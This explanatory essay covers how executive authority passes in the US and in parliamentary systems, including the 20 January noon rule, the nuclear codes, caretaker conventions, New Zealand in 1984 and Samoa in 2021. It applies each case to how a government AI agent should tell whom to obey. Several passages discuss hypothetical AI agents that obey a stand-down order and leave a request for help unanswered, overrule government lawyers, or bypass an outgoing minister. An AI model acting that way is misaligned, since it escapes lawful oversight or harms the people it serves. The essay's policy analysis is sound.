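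Sunstein replies that the rules can work even if they aren't binding. Each new Congress can choose to follow them as good practice, which would remove most of the constitutional problem. Both houses already pass a resolution before each count that repeats much of section 15, including the time, the tellers and the order of the states. According to the Congressional Research Service's description, though, these resolutions mostly cover the ceremony. A Congress that wanted firmer rules could add the one-fifth threshold and the two grounds for objection to the same resolution.

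The objection is probably correct in theory but less alarming than it sounds. Objectors would need a majority in both houses to throw out a state's votes in defiance of the ECRA. With that majority and enough signatures, they could also reject the votes as irregular while claiming to follow the law. The ECRA's main protection against them is that they would have to publicly give a reason that almost every election lawyer would recognise as false.

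An AI agent couldn't resolve that sort of crisis and shouldn't try. At most, it could usefully report that the announced result doesn't match the states' certificates and keep working for the incumbent's administration until the term ends.

### The count as a trigger

The count transfers no executive power. It settles who has won, but the winner cannot give an agency a single order that afternoon.

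The count is more final than any earlier step. A court can replace a state's certificate and Congress can reject an elector's vote, but Title 3 has no procedure for reopening a completed count. Once the count is complete, the main thing that could change who takes office is a death or some other failure to qualify.

The incumbent has little formal control over the count. The vice president presides but cannot lawfully decide anything important. Congress sets the date by law, so the president could veto a change of date but could not make one alone. The risk comes mostly from Congress, where a large minority can cause delay and a majority in both houses could change the result. People with no official role can also interrupt the count by force, as happened in 2021.

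The result is easy to verify. Television carries the session live, both houses record the announcement in their journals, and the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) printed each candidate's total. But even the official record can contain mistakes, and Congress had to correct its account of the 2025 session, which had first used "his" for Harris. A mistake in a vote total would matter more, so an agent should check at least two of these sources.

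This makes the count a good source for the name of the next president. An agency could enter the names of both winners in its systems after 6 January, check them against the journals, and leave the change inactive until the term begins. In the grants example, the agent would still take its instructions on the five-year agreement from the incumbent's appointee, even with confirmed information about who the next president would be.

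## Why does command pass only at noon on 20 January?

Congress normally confirms the winner by 6 January, but the incumbent keeps the president's powers for another two weeks because the term of office has a fixed end. At noon on 20 January the incumbent loses those powers, even if nobody is ready to take over. An AI system built to replace one name with another would handle this correctly in an ordinary year, but not in a year when there is no successor to name.

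### An ending and a beginning

The original Constitution set no date for the start of a presidential term. The country's previous government chose 4 March 1789 as the new government's first day, and later terms kept that date, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Terms Amendment*, an essay by the law professor Brian Kalt. By the twentieth century, the four-month wait after the election was causing trouble, mostly because defeated members of Congress kept making laws. Senator George Norris proposed an earlier date in 1922, but House leaders resisted for years. Congress did not send the Twentieth Amendment to the states until March 1932. While the states were ratifying it, Franklin Roosevelt waited until 4 March 1933 to take office, in the middle of the Great Depression. His second term, in 1937, was the first to begin on 20 January.

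Under section 1 of the U.S. Congress' *Twentieth Amendment to the Constitution* (1933), the terms of the president and vice president end unconditionally at noon on 20 January. Many officials lawfully stay in their posts until a successor is ready, but a president can't. The term ends even if the House is deadlocked, the winner is in hospital, or the incumbent is still in the Oval Office.

The next term begins at the same moment, but a person can fill it only after being chosen and qualifying, which means meeting the legal requirements to take office. Section 3 covers a president-elect who has "failed to qualify". According to the Heritage Foundation essay, the drafters of Section 3 meant the phrase as a catch-all for disability, disqualification, an unresolved election or anything else that left nobody able to take the oath.

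A defeated president who claims to have won is claiming a new term, because no law can extend the old one. Like any other candidate's claim, it depends on the electors' votes and the count in Congress. An AI agent can handle a president who refuses to leave without a special rule, by treating the incumbent's authority as ended at noon and then looking for someone who has qualified.

### Does the oath make the president?

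Under Article II of the Constitution, a president must take an oath "before he enter on the Execution of his Office". Lawyers disagree about whether someone who hasn't yet taken it is already president.

The more common view is that a president takes office before taking the oath. Justia's *Oath of Office*, part of an annotated Constitution, notes that the Second Congress assumed George Washington had taken office on 4 March 1789, although he did not take the oath until 30 April. The Heritage Foundation's *Oath of Office* describes the same order, in which a president assumes the office, takes the oath, and only then uses the powers. James Monroe's second term began on Sunday 4 March 1821, but he took the oath the next day, according to the White House Historical Association.

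Others think a new president must take the oath before becoming president. In 2009 a musical performance delayed Barack Obama's oath until about six minutes after noon. A commentator at the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, argued that Obama did not automatically become president at noon, because a new president has to accept the job by saying so. Gant had raised the same question in *Musings on a constitutional mystery*, after Bill Clinton finished his second oath about five minutes late in 1997. Gant thought the oath appeared to be a precondition for becoming president, but also considered a looser reading, under which a president has to take it only as soon as practicable.

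If the oath does come first, Joe Biden may have held the president's powers for those few minutes in 2009. Section 3 makes the vice president-elect act as president when the president-elect has failed to qualify, and Biden had already taken his own oath. The drafters probably did not intend a delay caused by a long piece of music to have that effect. The common view avoids that result and fits the wording of Article II at least as well.

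An early oath has no effect until noon. Biden took the oath about 12 minutes early in 2021, according to the Press Herald. Turley (2021), a law professor, wrote that this made the oath "prospective, not transformative", and that Trump remained president until noon.

An AI agent can avoid this argument by accepting the new president's orders from noon or from the oath, whichever is later. Both sides agree that the old president's term ends at noon and that the new president must take the oath before using the office's powers. The wait for the oath would usually last a few minutes at most, and a president-elect who had to respond to an attack could recite it in seconds.

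### If nobody has won by noon

The House may still be trying to choose a president on 20 January, or a dispute may have kept Congress from finishing its count. In either case the incumbent's term still ends. What happens next depends on who is left:

| Situation at noon | Who has the president's powers | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The president-elect has qualified | The new president | Twentieth Amendment, §1 |
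| The president-elect has died | The vice president-elect, who becomes president | Twentieth Amendment, §3 |
| There is no president-elect, or the president-elect has failed to qualify | The vice president-elect, who acts as president until a president qualifies | Twentieth Amendment, §3 |
| Neither a president nor a vice president has qualified | The Speaker of the House, or the next person in line, who acts as president until one of them does | Title 3, §19 |

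The last row comes from a 1947 law. The U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024) requires the Speaker to resign as Speaker and as a member of the House before acting as president. The president pro tempore of the Senate, normally a long-serving senator from the majority party, is next in line, followed by the confirmed members of the Cabinet in order of their departments' seniority, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016).

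No election dispute has lasted past the start of a term, so nobody has tested these rules on an inauguration day. The 1876 election came closest, according to Ballotpedia's *Who is the president if election results are unknown* (2020).

The rules might well work badly. Kalt (2024), in *A Distinct System for Presidential Succession on Inauguration Day*, criticises Congress for using a single system that ignores the "distinctive needs" of that day. For example, a Speaker might have to give up a seat in Congress to act as president for one afternoon while the House finished choosing somebody else. If neither congressional leader could or would serve, the president's powers would go to a member of the Cabinet. At noon on 20 January every confirmed member of the Cabinet is the outgoing president's appointee, so the incumbent's side could keep the presidency for a while without having won it. Ballotpedia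 also expects lawsuits if disputed House races left Congress itself incomplete.

An acting president can also lose the role quickly if someone higher in the line of succession becomes available or the House chooses a president. An agency might have to recognise three people in a week, each with the full powers of the office while holding it.

### Leaving the entry blank

Most software keeps a setting until someone changes it. If an agency's AI systems stored the name of the president this way, and nobody entered a new name on 20 January, the systems would keep following the old president. This would be legally wrong, and it would reward an incumbent who obstructed the election of a successor. The entry should expire automatically at noon, even if the agency has no name to replace it.

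A US president's term ends at noon on 20 January even if no successor has been chosen. Many people would find this alarming because it risks a short gap in leadership, but it prevents a president from staying in power by blocking the choice of a successor. Parliamentary systems usually keep the old government in place with limited powers until a new one is ready. An AI system's designers shouldn't accidentally reverse the American choice by making the system defer to the incumbent until there is a successor.

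Most of the government could keep working with the entry blank. The Twentieth Amendment ends the terms of members of Congress on 3 January and those of the president and vice president on 20 January, but it doesn't remove career officials or military officers. Laws and earlier orders stay in force. Political appointees usually resign when their president leaves, but any who haven't resigned keep their posts until somebody dismisses them. An agent that prepares grants could keep processing payments officials had already approved and hold anything that needed the president's decision.

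Some AI systems can't wait for a vacancy at the top of the chain of command to be filled. An air defence system, for example, needs standing instructions that commanders have approved in advance, and it should keep following them during the vacancy. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that directs the military to use AI that respects the chain of command, doesn't cover such a vacancy, though the commanders below the president would still have their authority.

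### What a defeated president can still do

A defeated incumbent has the same legal powers on 19 January as before the election. George H. W. Bush, for example, lost to Bill Clinton in November 1992. In December he sent troops to Somalia and pardoned six former officials over the Iran-Contra affair, and in January he ordered air strikes on Iraq.

Some of these decisions are much harder to undo than others. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first afternoon. Repealing a regulation already in force usually means going through the rulemaking process again, which can take a year or more. Pardons and air strikes can't be undone at all.

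The incumbent can also change who receives the orders. A president can relieve military commanders and replace them, as Abraham Lincoln did repeatedly, according to Brookings' *Does the president have the power to fire or punish military officers?* (2025). Dismissing an officer from the armed forces altogether takes a court-martial or, in time of war, the president's order. Trump dismissed his defense secretary, Mark Esper, six days after the 2020 election and put Christopher Miller in charge of the Pentagon. An agent that took instructions from the defense secretary would have had to follow Miller from that day, because Trump had the authority to appoint an acting replacement.

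The legality of an order depends on what it requires and on the powers of the person who gives it, so losing an election doesn't make a president's orders unlawful. The military rules described in Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* don't list an election loss among the reasons a general order is unlawful. Under those rules, a general order is lawful unless it conflicts with the Constitution, federal law or a lawful order from higher up, or exceeds the authority of the official who issued it.

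The rule also has a practical purpose. If the incumbent's orders began to lose force after the vote, every official and AI agent would have to decide independently who had won and how much those orders still counted. The winner couldn't lawfully give orders until noon on 20 January, so nobody would be clearly in command for eleven weeks, and a foreign enemy would know the dates in advance.

### Orders meant to keep the incumbent in office

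Anthony Ghiotto, a law professor and former Air Force lawyer, imagines a president who loses an election, fails in court, and announces that he won't leave office. As protests grow, the president declares an insurgency, blames it on his opponent, and orders a military unit to kill him. Ghiotto asks whether the officers who received that order would recognise it as unlawful.

The legal standard comes largely from the trial of Lieutenant William Calley, whose soldiers murdered villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Soldiers who commit a crime under orders have a defence unless they knew the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Military courts presume that an order to carry out a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The presumption doesn't apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit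 a crime.

Ghiotto argues that a president could make even a terrible order look lawful. Federal law generally bars the military from domestic law enforcement, but the Insurrection Act lets a president use troops to enforce federal law after deciding that a rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to do so through the courts. Congress did not define "insurrection" or "rebellion" in the act, or limit how long a deployment can last. In 1827 the Supreme Court treated the president's judgement that an emergency exists as conclusive. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could then write a memo approving the order, and few officers have the training to dispute it.

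The assassination is probably the part least likely to succeed, because most officers would see that killing a candidate is wrong, whatever the memo contained. Ghiotto's milder examples are more worrying, such as an order to stand down while a mob storms the Capitol. Soldiers might obey that order by doing nothing, and an AI agent could do the same by leaving a request for help unanswered.

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional authority, and at least a presumption of immunity for other official acts. Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform* suggests that an order to kill unarmed civilians, which everyone would once have considered unlawful, is now less clearly so. This is probably an overstatement because, as Ghiotto points out, immunity protects the president from prosecution without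 changing what the law forbids a soldier to do. The same Just Security article makes a stronger point about pardons. A president who can pardon anyone for a federal crime can remove much of the legal risk of obeying an unlawful order.

It also cites an executive order under which only the president and the attorney general give authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch. Neither building that rule into an agency's AI agent nor leaving it out is acceptable as a general policy. With the rule, the agent would have to accept the incumbent's reading of election law, including a reading under which the incumbent had won. Without it, the agent might overrule the government's lawyers whenever it disagreed with them.

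A narrower test would be whether the order would be lawful if the incumbent had won. A president who had won could lawfully sign a five-year funding agreement on 12 January, appoint a new defense secretary or order an air strike abroad, so an agent shouldn't refuse to help with these just because the president lost. Even a president who had won couldn't lawfully falsify a state's certificate, stop Congress from counting the votes, or have the other candidate killed. An agent should refuse to help with these whoever asks, even if it is given a legal memo defending them.

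This test catches orders that attack the transfer of power, but it can't detect motives. A president might replace a commander to get a more obedient one, or send troops to a city with the real aim of intimidating election officials. Both orders could be lawful on the facts available to the agent. The agent's best option is probably to keep a record, pass the order to a person with legal training, and carry it out if that person approves. Just Security similarly advises military lawyers to document and report any conflict between the law and the president's version of it.

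An AI agent would have some advantages over Ghiotto's officers, since it could know the statutes and has no career to protect. But an agency can rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes without anyone outside noticing, whereas removing a general takes longer and usually makes the news. Ghiotto counts at least three people between the president's order and its execution, any one of whom could refuse. If the same model advised all three, a single error in its legal reasoning could get past each of them.

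### What the military did in January 2021

On 3 January 2021 the *Washington Post* published a letter from all ten living former defense secretaries, including Esper. According to Seyler (2021), in *Defense secretaries' letter warning Trump was signed by all*, former defense official Eric Edelman drafted it in consultation with Dick Cheney and collected the signatures between New Year's Eve and New Year's Day.

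Carter, Cheney and colleagues, in *All 10 living former defense secretaries*, noted that officials had completed recounts and audits, courts had dealt with the challenges, governors had certified the results and the electors had voted. They wrote that "the time for questioning the results has passed". They warned that using the military to settle the dispute would be unlawful and that officials who ordered it or took part could face criminal penalties. They called on Miller and his staff to help the incoming administration fully, but did not ask anyone to obey Biden yet.

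The letter had no legal force, since none of its signers still held the office. It's hard to know whether it changed anything, because no order to use the military in that way became public. It probably helped mainly by showing officers that Republicans and Democrats who had run the Pentagon agreed on the rule before anybody had to apply it.

On 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. JURIST's *The Gold Code Standard Revisited* (2021) quotes her as saying that she asked about precautions to stop "an unstable President" from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley said he had answered her questions about the process. According to a *New York Times* report in the NZ Herald, he made no commitment, and cutting Trump out of the nuclear chain of command would have been illegal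 unless the Cabinet had invoked the Twenty-fifth Amendment or the Senate had convicted him after impeachment.

A president's command can lawfully end before noon on 20 January. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president then becomes acting president. On 12 January 2021 the House voted 223–205 to ask Mike Pence to do this, and he refused. If Pence had invoked the amendment, he would have taken command, not Biden. An AI agent's record of who is president therefore has to allow for an early change to someone other than the election winner.

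The Joint Chiefs sent their own message to the armed forces on the day of that vote, according to the Pentagon's record, *Message to the Joint Force* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2021). In *From the Chiefs of the Joint Staff*, Milley, Hyten and colleagues (2021) condemned the riot and wrote that any act to disrupt the constitutional process was illegal. They told the troops that Biden would "become our 46th Commander in Chief" on 20 January, as the states, the courts and Congress had confirmed.

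The memorandum is a good model for an instruction to an AI system because a soldier who read it would have known whom to follow on 19 January and on the 20th. The chiefs named the next commander, gave the date and stated whose decisions they were relying on. They waited for Congress to finish its count and issued the memorandum five days later. They also wrote that the military would obey lawful orders from civilian leaders, who until 20 January were still Trump and his appointees.

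The memorandum was a message about what the law already required, not an operational order. As Ghiotto explains, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs mainly advises the president and the defense secretary and has no operational command over troops. Biden would have become commander-in-chief without the memorandum.

### The nuclear codes

The military already has one system that switches from one president to the next at a set time. An aide always stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds the equipment and procedures for ordering a nuclear strike. The president carries a card, the "biscuit", with codes that prove who is giving the order. At a normal inauguration both presidents are on the same platform, and few people notice the briefcase pass from one to the other.

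Trump was still president when he left for Florida about three hours before Biden's oath, so he took a nuclear briefcase with him, and his codes worked until noon. According to AFP's *Delicate dance* (2021), a second active briefcase was therefore waiting near Biden, for the first time in a transfer of power. This was fairly easy to arrange because there are always three briefcases, including one for the vice president and one spare.

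Garrett Graff, a journalist, told Coffee or Die Magazine that the important change was in Trump's authority, not in the codes. If Trump had telephoned the Pentagon that afternoon and read out a correct code, the officers there would have known that he was no longer president. Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons expert quoted by KION, said that Trump alone had the legal authority to order a strike until one second before noon.

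An agency could copy two safeguards from this arrangement. The new president's credentials are ready before they are valid, so nobody has to issue them in a hurry on the day, and the old credentials stop working without the outgoing president handing anything over. The officers who check the order are a third safeguard, but an AI agent has an equivalent only if it checks who holds the office as well as whether the password is right.

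Press reports disagree about when Biden's codes started to work. AFP reported that he received them at noon. A *New York Times* report, prepared before the ceremony and published in the NZ Herald, said they would start working as soon as he took the oath. Biden took it 12 minutes before noon, so if the second report is right, two people may briefly have had working codes, although only one had the authority to use them. The Pentagon didn't discuss its preparations, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. An agency that tied an AI system's new permissions to the oath alone would create the same overlap.

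Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studies nuclear command, saw no technical reason for the handover to fail, but he thought Trump's absence added unnecessary risk. The handover also depended on Trump's appointees, who still ran the Pentagon and prepared for Biden's takeover, as they should have. An agency's outgoing managers would likewise have to set up the change in its AI systems before they left.

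### Noon as a trigger

The winner gains the president's powers only at noon on 20 January, so command should pass then, provided that the new president has taken the oath. Switching later would leave those powers with someone who no longer holds the office.

The end of the incumbent's term is also final. No court-ordered recount can change it, and Congress can't extend the term without a constitutional amendment. The new president's position is normally just as secure, but an acting president may have to give way within days, so an agent should check the record of who holds command more often until a president has qualified.

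Nobody can delay the end of the president's term at noon, but the people who run an agency's computers answer to the incumbent until then, and they could change a setting the night before or fail to act when the time comes. The agency would reduce this risk by setting an expiry date months earlier that no single official can alter. Naming the successor depends on more people. The House, the Senate or a Speaker who hesitates to resign could each leave the office empty for a time, although none could keep the old president in it.

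Software can easily check the time, and an agency should already have the winner's name from the electoral count. The oath is televised, though an agency would probably want an official to confirm it. An acting president is harder to verify, because Congress doesn't seem to have required an official announcement of who has taken over under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947. If two people claimed the role, an AI agent would have to leave the entry for president blank until a court or Congress resolved the dispute.

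## When does power pass in a parliamentary system?

Parliamentary systems usually have no fixed time for the transfer of power, unlike the United States, where a new president's term begins at noon on 20 January. The old government stays in office until the head of state appoints a new one, which can take a few hours or more than a year. An AI system that works for such a government can't rely on the date and time to tell when the old prime minister's authority ends. It has to wait for the appointment, and the incumbent has some influence over its timing.

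### A government without a term of office

British voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons but do not vote directly for a prime minister. The job goes to whoever can "command the confidence" of the Commons, meaning that enough members will vote to keep the government in power. Britain has no single written constitution, so the usual guide to these rules is the Cabinet Office's *The Cabinet Manual* (2011), a handbook for ministers and civil servants. Prime ministers hold office "unless and until they resign". When one does, the monarch invites the person who seems most likely to have the confidence of the Commons to form a government. The appointment takes effect at a private audience with the monarch.

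A UK parliament can last no more than five years, but prime ministers don't lose office when it ends or when voters elect a new parliament. The monarch could in theory dismiss a prime minister who refused to resign, though no monarch has done so since 1834.

In Australia and New Zealand, a governor-general appoints the prime minister on the king's behalf. The power to dismiss a prime minister is less theoretical there, since Australia's governor-general dismissed Gough Whitlam in 1975. The governor-general can also appoint a prime minister before the count is finished. Anthony Albanese became Australia's prime minister on 23 May 2022, two days after the election, when his party was not yet certain of a majority. The governor-general only had to judge that Albanese could govern, and the defeated prime minister had already conceded.

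### Britain in 2010, 2024 and 2026

Labour won a large majority on 4 July 2024. Rishi Sunak resigned the next morning, and the king appointed Keir Starmer around midday. Under Cabinet Office guidance, a prime minister resigns immediately when another party wins a majority. An AI agent in a British ministry would have had to switch its deference from Sunak to Starmer within a day of the vote.

A handover this fast works only because preparation begins before the election, when the prime minister authorises the main opposition parties to hold confidential talks with civil servants. The opposition's spokespeople ask how each department is organised and describe the changes they would make. Civil servants can ask about the opposition's policies but don't normally give advice on them. Ministers don't attend the talks or receive a report. For the election of May 2010, the talks could begin on 1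 January 2009, sixteen months before the vote. If an AI agent helped civil servants prepare for these talks, it would have to avoid sharing what it learned with the ministers it normally worked for.

The 2010 election gave no party a majority. The Conservatives won the most seats, but Gordon Brown, the Labour prime minister, stayed in Downing Street while the parties negotiated. Some Conservatives accused the cabinet secretary, Gus O'Donnell, of giving Labour an unfair first chance to form a coalition. In *That Cabinet Manual in full*, McLean writes that O'Donnell had drafted guidance on such a result that February, at Brown's request, and had based it on New Zealand's version. McLean concludes that Brown was entitled to stay. The Independent calculated that he might in theory have had until 25 May, when the new parliament was due to open.

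Brown authorised civil servants to support the talks. They had to support every party involved equally, and they continued to advise his government. During the talks, his chancellor, Alistair Darling, went to an emergency meeting of European finance ministers and consulted his Conservative and Liberal Democrat counterparts about it. On 11 May, five days after the vote, Brown resigned and the queen appointed David Cameron.

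Experts still disagree about whether Brown could have left sooner. If a prime minister resigned before the parties had agreed on a successor, the monarch would have to choose one without clear advice. Hazell (2015), in *Squatters and caretakers*, criticised the guidance for not settling whether the incumbent has a duty to stay until a successor is clear. A House of Lords committee had already concluded that there is no such duty. A gap between prime ministers would be awkward but manageable for an AI system, like a vacant presidency, as long as its operators had planned for one.

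Britain changed prime ministers on 20 July 2026 without an election. Andy Burnham had been leader-in-waiting for weeks after Starmer resigned as Labour leader, but he took office only when the king asked him to form a government, as Fortune (2026) reported from the palace's statement. Royal Central's *The most powerful woman you've probably never heard of* predicted that the country would have no prime minister for about half an hour, between Starmer's audience with the king and Burnham's. An agent built to check for a new leader only after a general election would have kept deferring to Starmer.

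The Burnham example also shows how Britain avoids something like the GSA's delay in 2020. In Civil Service World's *Simon Case*, the former cabinet secretary explains that civil servants have generally offered talks to every leadership candidate who meets the party's threshold for standing. He prefers this to having the cabinet secretary judge who is eligible, partly because an outgoing prime minister might otherwise favour someone. This arrangement suits a party contest with published rules, but it would not have settled who won Florida in 2000.

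Starmer told Parliament in June 2026 that the Cabinet Manual had become significantly out of date, most notably on general elections (Hansard, 2026). An agent that relied on the 2011 text would assume that a law on fixed election dates still applied, though Parliament repealed it in 2022. The government hopes to publish a second edition in early 2027, according to Civil Service World's *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings*. It has also told Parliament that the manual doesn't create new rules or conventions (UK Parliament, 2026). Ministers who wanted a rule on how AI systems should treat a change of government would therefore have to make it elsewhere before the manual could include it.

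### Germany and Belgium

In Germany, parliament elects the chancellor before the head of state appoints them. Under Article 63 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the federal president proposes a candidate and the Bundestag votes. The president must appoint a candidate who wins the votes of a majority of all members, not just of those present.

Germany voted on 23 February 2025. By early May the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had signed a coalition agreement to make Friedrich Merz chancellor. They held 328 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, and he needed 316 votes. On the morning of 6 May he got 310, so at least 18 members of his coalition had not voted for him. No chancellor candidate since the war had lost a first ballot after agreeing a coalition. The parties agreed to vote again that afternoon, and Merz won with 325. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier then appointed him,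 and he took his oath in the Bundestag.

An AI agent that had switched its deference when the parties signed their agreement would have been wrong on the morning of 6 May, and nobody could have known then how long it would stay wrong. If the deadlock had continued, the Bundestag would have had 14 days to elect someone by a majority of its members. After that, the candidate with the most votes in a final ballot would have won. If the winner lacked a majority, the president could have appointed them or called a new election.

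Olaf Scholz remained in charge throughout. A chancellor's term legally ends when a new Bundestag first meets, which was on 25 March, but the president can require the chancellor to stay on until a successor takes over. The term therefore has a legal end, somewhat as an American president's does, but the old chancellor keeps almost the same powers after it. In *Caretaker Government and the Evolution of Caretaker Conventions in New Zealand* (1998), Boston, Levine and colleagues reported that Germany had no rules or established conventions to limit an outgoing government. They thought this did little harm because voters usually made the next coalition obvious. That has become less true. After the September 2017 election, Angela Merkel needed almost six months to form her last government.

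Belgium often takes longer still. Its parties took 541 days to form a government after the election of June 2010, and 239 days after the election of 9 June 2024. Alexander De Croo, who had lost the 2024 election, ran the country as a caretaker until Bart De Wever and his ministers took their oaths before the king on 3 February 2025. A new Belgian government asks parliament for a vote of confidence within days of taking office, so an agent that waited for this vote would switch slightly late.

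An outgoing government in Belgium may deal only with "current affairs", which cover routine business, urgent matters and decisions already under way. Caretakers interpret this limit broadly when they have to. During the long wait for a new government in 2010–11, they prepared a budget and sent aircraft to Libya, both with parliament's support. Boston and colleagues found that Dutch caretakers who stayed for six months also introduced budgets and made appointments. A limit strict enough for a two-week handover would stop a government from functioning if the handover took eight months.

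### What a caretaker may do

The caretaker convention is the practice by which a government avoids major new decisions around an election or until a successor is appointed. Most parliamentary countries have some version of it. Britain, Australia and New Zealand have written theirs down:

| | United Kingdom | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | With the election campaign, after an unclear result, or when the government loses a confidence vote | When the governor-general dissolves the House of Representatives | After a general election, or when the government clearly loses the confidence of parliament |
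| What it restrains | New long-term action, such as major policies, large or contentious contracts and some senior appointments | Major policy decisions, significant appointments and major contracts | New policies, and significant or controversial decisions |
| When it ends | Often when the monarch appoints a new prime minister, or when the Commons has tested the government's support | When the result is clear or, if the government changes, at the new one's appointment | When the new administration is appointed |
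| Do courts enforce it? | No | No | No |

The *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes the Australian conventions. They apply before anyone has voted, because ministers no longer answer to a sitting House and might lose the election. New Zealand's version is in the *Cabinet Manual 2023*, from its own Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

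The Australian guidance covers almost the same case as the five-year funding agreement in the American example, because it lists new grant agreements among the undertakings to avoid. Officials judge whether an agreement is "major" by its value and by whether it is routine, entrenches a contested policy or needs a minister's approval. If the agreement can't wait, the minister can consult the opposition, or the agency can add a clause that lets the next government end it. The minister has to listen to the opposition but doesn't need its consent.

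New Zealand's officials take similar steps in a set order when nobody knows who will govern next. They postpone a decision if they can. If they can't, they make a temporary arrangement, such as extending a contract for a few months. The government decides only if neither is possible, after consulting other parties to find out whether most of parliament would agree. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says there are "no hard and fast rules" and leaves the final decision to the caretaker prime minister.

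That discretion caused arguments in 1996, when New Zealand first used proportional representation and took two months to form a government. A regional health authority was about to award a contract for heart surgery that involved a private company. New Zealand First, which both main parties were courting, opposed private involvement in public health. The health minister, Jenny Shipley, told the authority to wait. This avoided binding the next government, but it also changed a policy in force before the election, which a caretaker is supposed to leave alone. Boston and colleagues think she was almost certainly right. At a seminar the next year, most of the officials and academics took a pragmatic view of such decisions, but a minority argued that a caretaker needs the new parliament's authority to reverse anything.

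An AI agent told to "follow the caretaker convention" would face the same conflict. It would need to know whether stopping a contract counts as restraint or as a new decision, and senior officials who had worked with the rule for years disagreed about that.

The conventions are also weakly enforced. An Australian or British court would not cancel a contract because a caretaker government should have left it to its successor. But in Belgium, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, can annul a decision that goes beyond current affairs. Elsewhere, a government that breaks the convention mostly risks criticism. Britain also has a check on spending: the senior civil servant responsible for a department's money can object to a proposal and require the minister to order it in writing. If this happens while Parliament is dissolved, the department should normally publish the order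 at once.

Restrictions are looser when Britain's governing party changes its leader. No formal limits apply, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank, although Boris Johnson's ministers chose in 2022 to announce no new policy until his successor was in place.

Even the start of a caretaker period can be hard for outsiders to identify. On 27 March 2025, Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet posted on X that the government was in caretaker mode. InvestorDaily's *Caretaker mode or not?* (2025) reported that Albanese had declined that day to say when he would call the election. He called it the next day. An agent that trusted the department's post would have started postponing contracts about a day early, which would have done little harm, but trusting a premature post that announced a new prime minister would do much more.

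### New Zealand, 1984

The best-known rule about what a defeated government owes its successor came out of a currency crisis. On 14 July 1984 New Zealand's Labour Party, led by David Lange, beat the National Party, which had governed for almost nine years. Robert Muldoon was both prime minister and finance minister. The government set the exchange rate, and many investors had been selling New Zealand dollars throughout the campaign because they expected Labour to lower it. The day after the vote, the Reserve Bank stopped all foreign exchange dealing to halt the selling.

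The bank advised the government to devalue urgently. Lange wanted to follow the advice but couldn't, because a new government could not take office until officials had returned the final results, at least ten days later. Muldoon could have devalued at once, but he thought it was the wrong policy, and he still considered himself the prime minister of the legal government.

On 16 July the two men argued through television interviews, which NZ On Screen has preserved. Muldoon urged Lange to join him in publicly promising not to devalue. Lange called the idea "nonsense", accused Muldoon of economic sabotage and said the country had reached "a constitutional crisis", according to RNZ (2017). He also appealed to the National Party to stop its leader, since he could not do so himself.

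Jim McLay, the outgoing attorney-general, saw Muldoon at eight the next morning. In a talk reported by the NZ Herald, he later described a "very unpleasant" conversation of about 15 minutes. McLay told Muldoon that an outgoing government was only a caretaker and had to act as the new government asked, and that his colleagues would "have to force the issue" if he refused. The governor-general, Sir David Beattie, told McLay afterwards that he would have acted on McLay's advice, which presumably could have included replacing Muldoon. Muldoon gave way at a cabinet meeting soon after seeing McLay, and presented this as his own decision to take Lange's advice. New Zealand devalued by 20 per cent, according to McDermott and Sethi's *Devaluing the dollar*.

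McLay set out the principle in a press statement the same day. Once it is clear who will govern next, the outgoing government should start nothing new. On any matter too important to wait, it should act on the incoming government's advice, "even if the outgoing government disagrees". An official committee adopted very similar wording in 1986, both main parties accepted it when the government changed in 1990, and it is still in the Cabinet Manual.

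Boston and colleagues call Muldoon's first refusal "plainly wrong", because a government that has clearly lost should defer to its successor on urgent decisions. They mention that Malcolm Fraser had devalued the Australian dollar at the incoming government's request a year earlier, but concede that nobody in New Zealand had previously stated the rule in this form. Muldoon was right that he was still prime minister, and officials could not have acted on Lange's word alone, but he was wrong to think that his office entitled him to decide.

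Under the settlement, Muldoon's ministers kept the legal power to act, while Lange decided what they would do. If the Reserve Bank had used an AI agent, the agent should have rejected an order from Lange on Sunday 15 July and carried out the same order from Muldoon's government on the Tuesday. The convention puts a duty on outgoing ministers but doesn't give the winner's team the right to direct officials or their software. An agent that bypassed the outgoing minister would be claiming to enforce a rule that no court enforces.

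The rule also depends on cooperation from the losing side, which came in 1984 only because senior ministers were prepared to turn against their leader. New Zealand has since made the rule less necessary. Under the Constitution Act 1986, people who stood in the election can become ministers before officials confirm that they won their seats, so a new government with a clear victory no longer has to wait for the final results before taking office.

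### Samoa, 2021

In Samoa, the dispute was over whether an appointment had happened at all. The Human Rights Protection Party (HRPP) had governed for about forty years when it faced a new party, FAST, in the election of 9 April 2021. Each party won 25 of the 51 seats, and the one independent member joined FAST, giving it a majority. The electoral commissioner then recommended an extra seat for an HRPP woman to meet a constitutional quota, which tied the parties at 26 each. The Supreme Court cancelled the extra seat on 17 May.

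Samoa's constitution requires parliament to meet within 45 days of a general election. The head of state called it for Monday 24 May, the last possible day, but suspended the meeting late on Saturday night without giving a reason. The Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful at an emergency hearing on Sunday. That evening the outgoing Speaker announced that he was postponing the meeting anyway, and he had the building locked. On Monday morning the country's judges arrived under police escort and couldn't get in.

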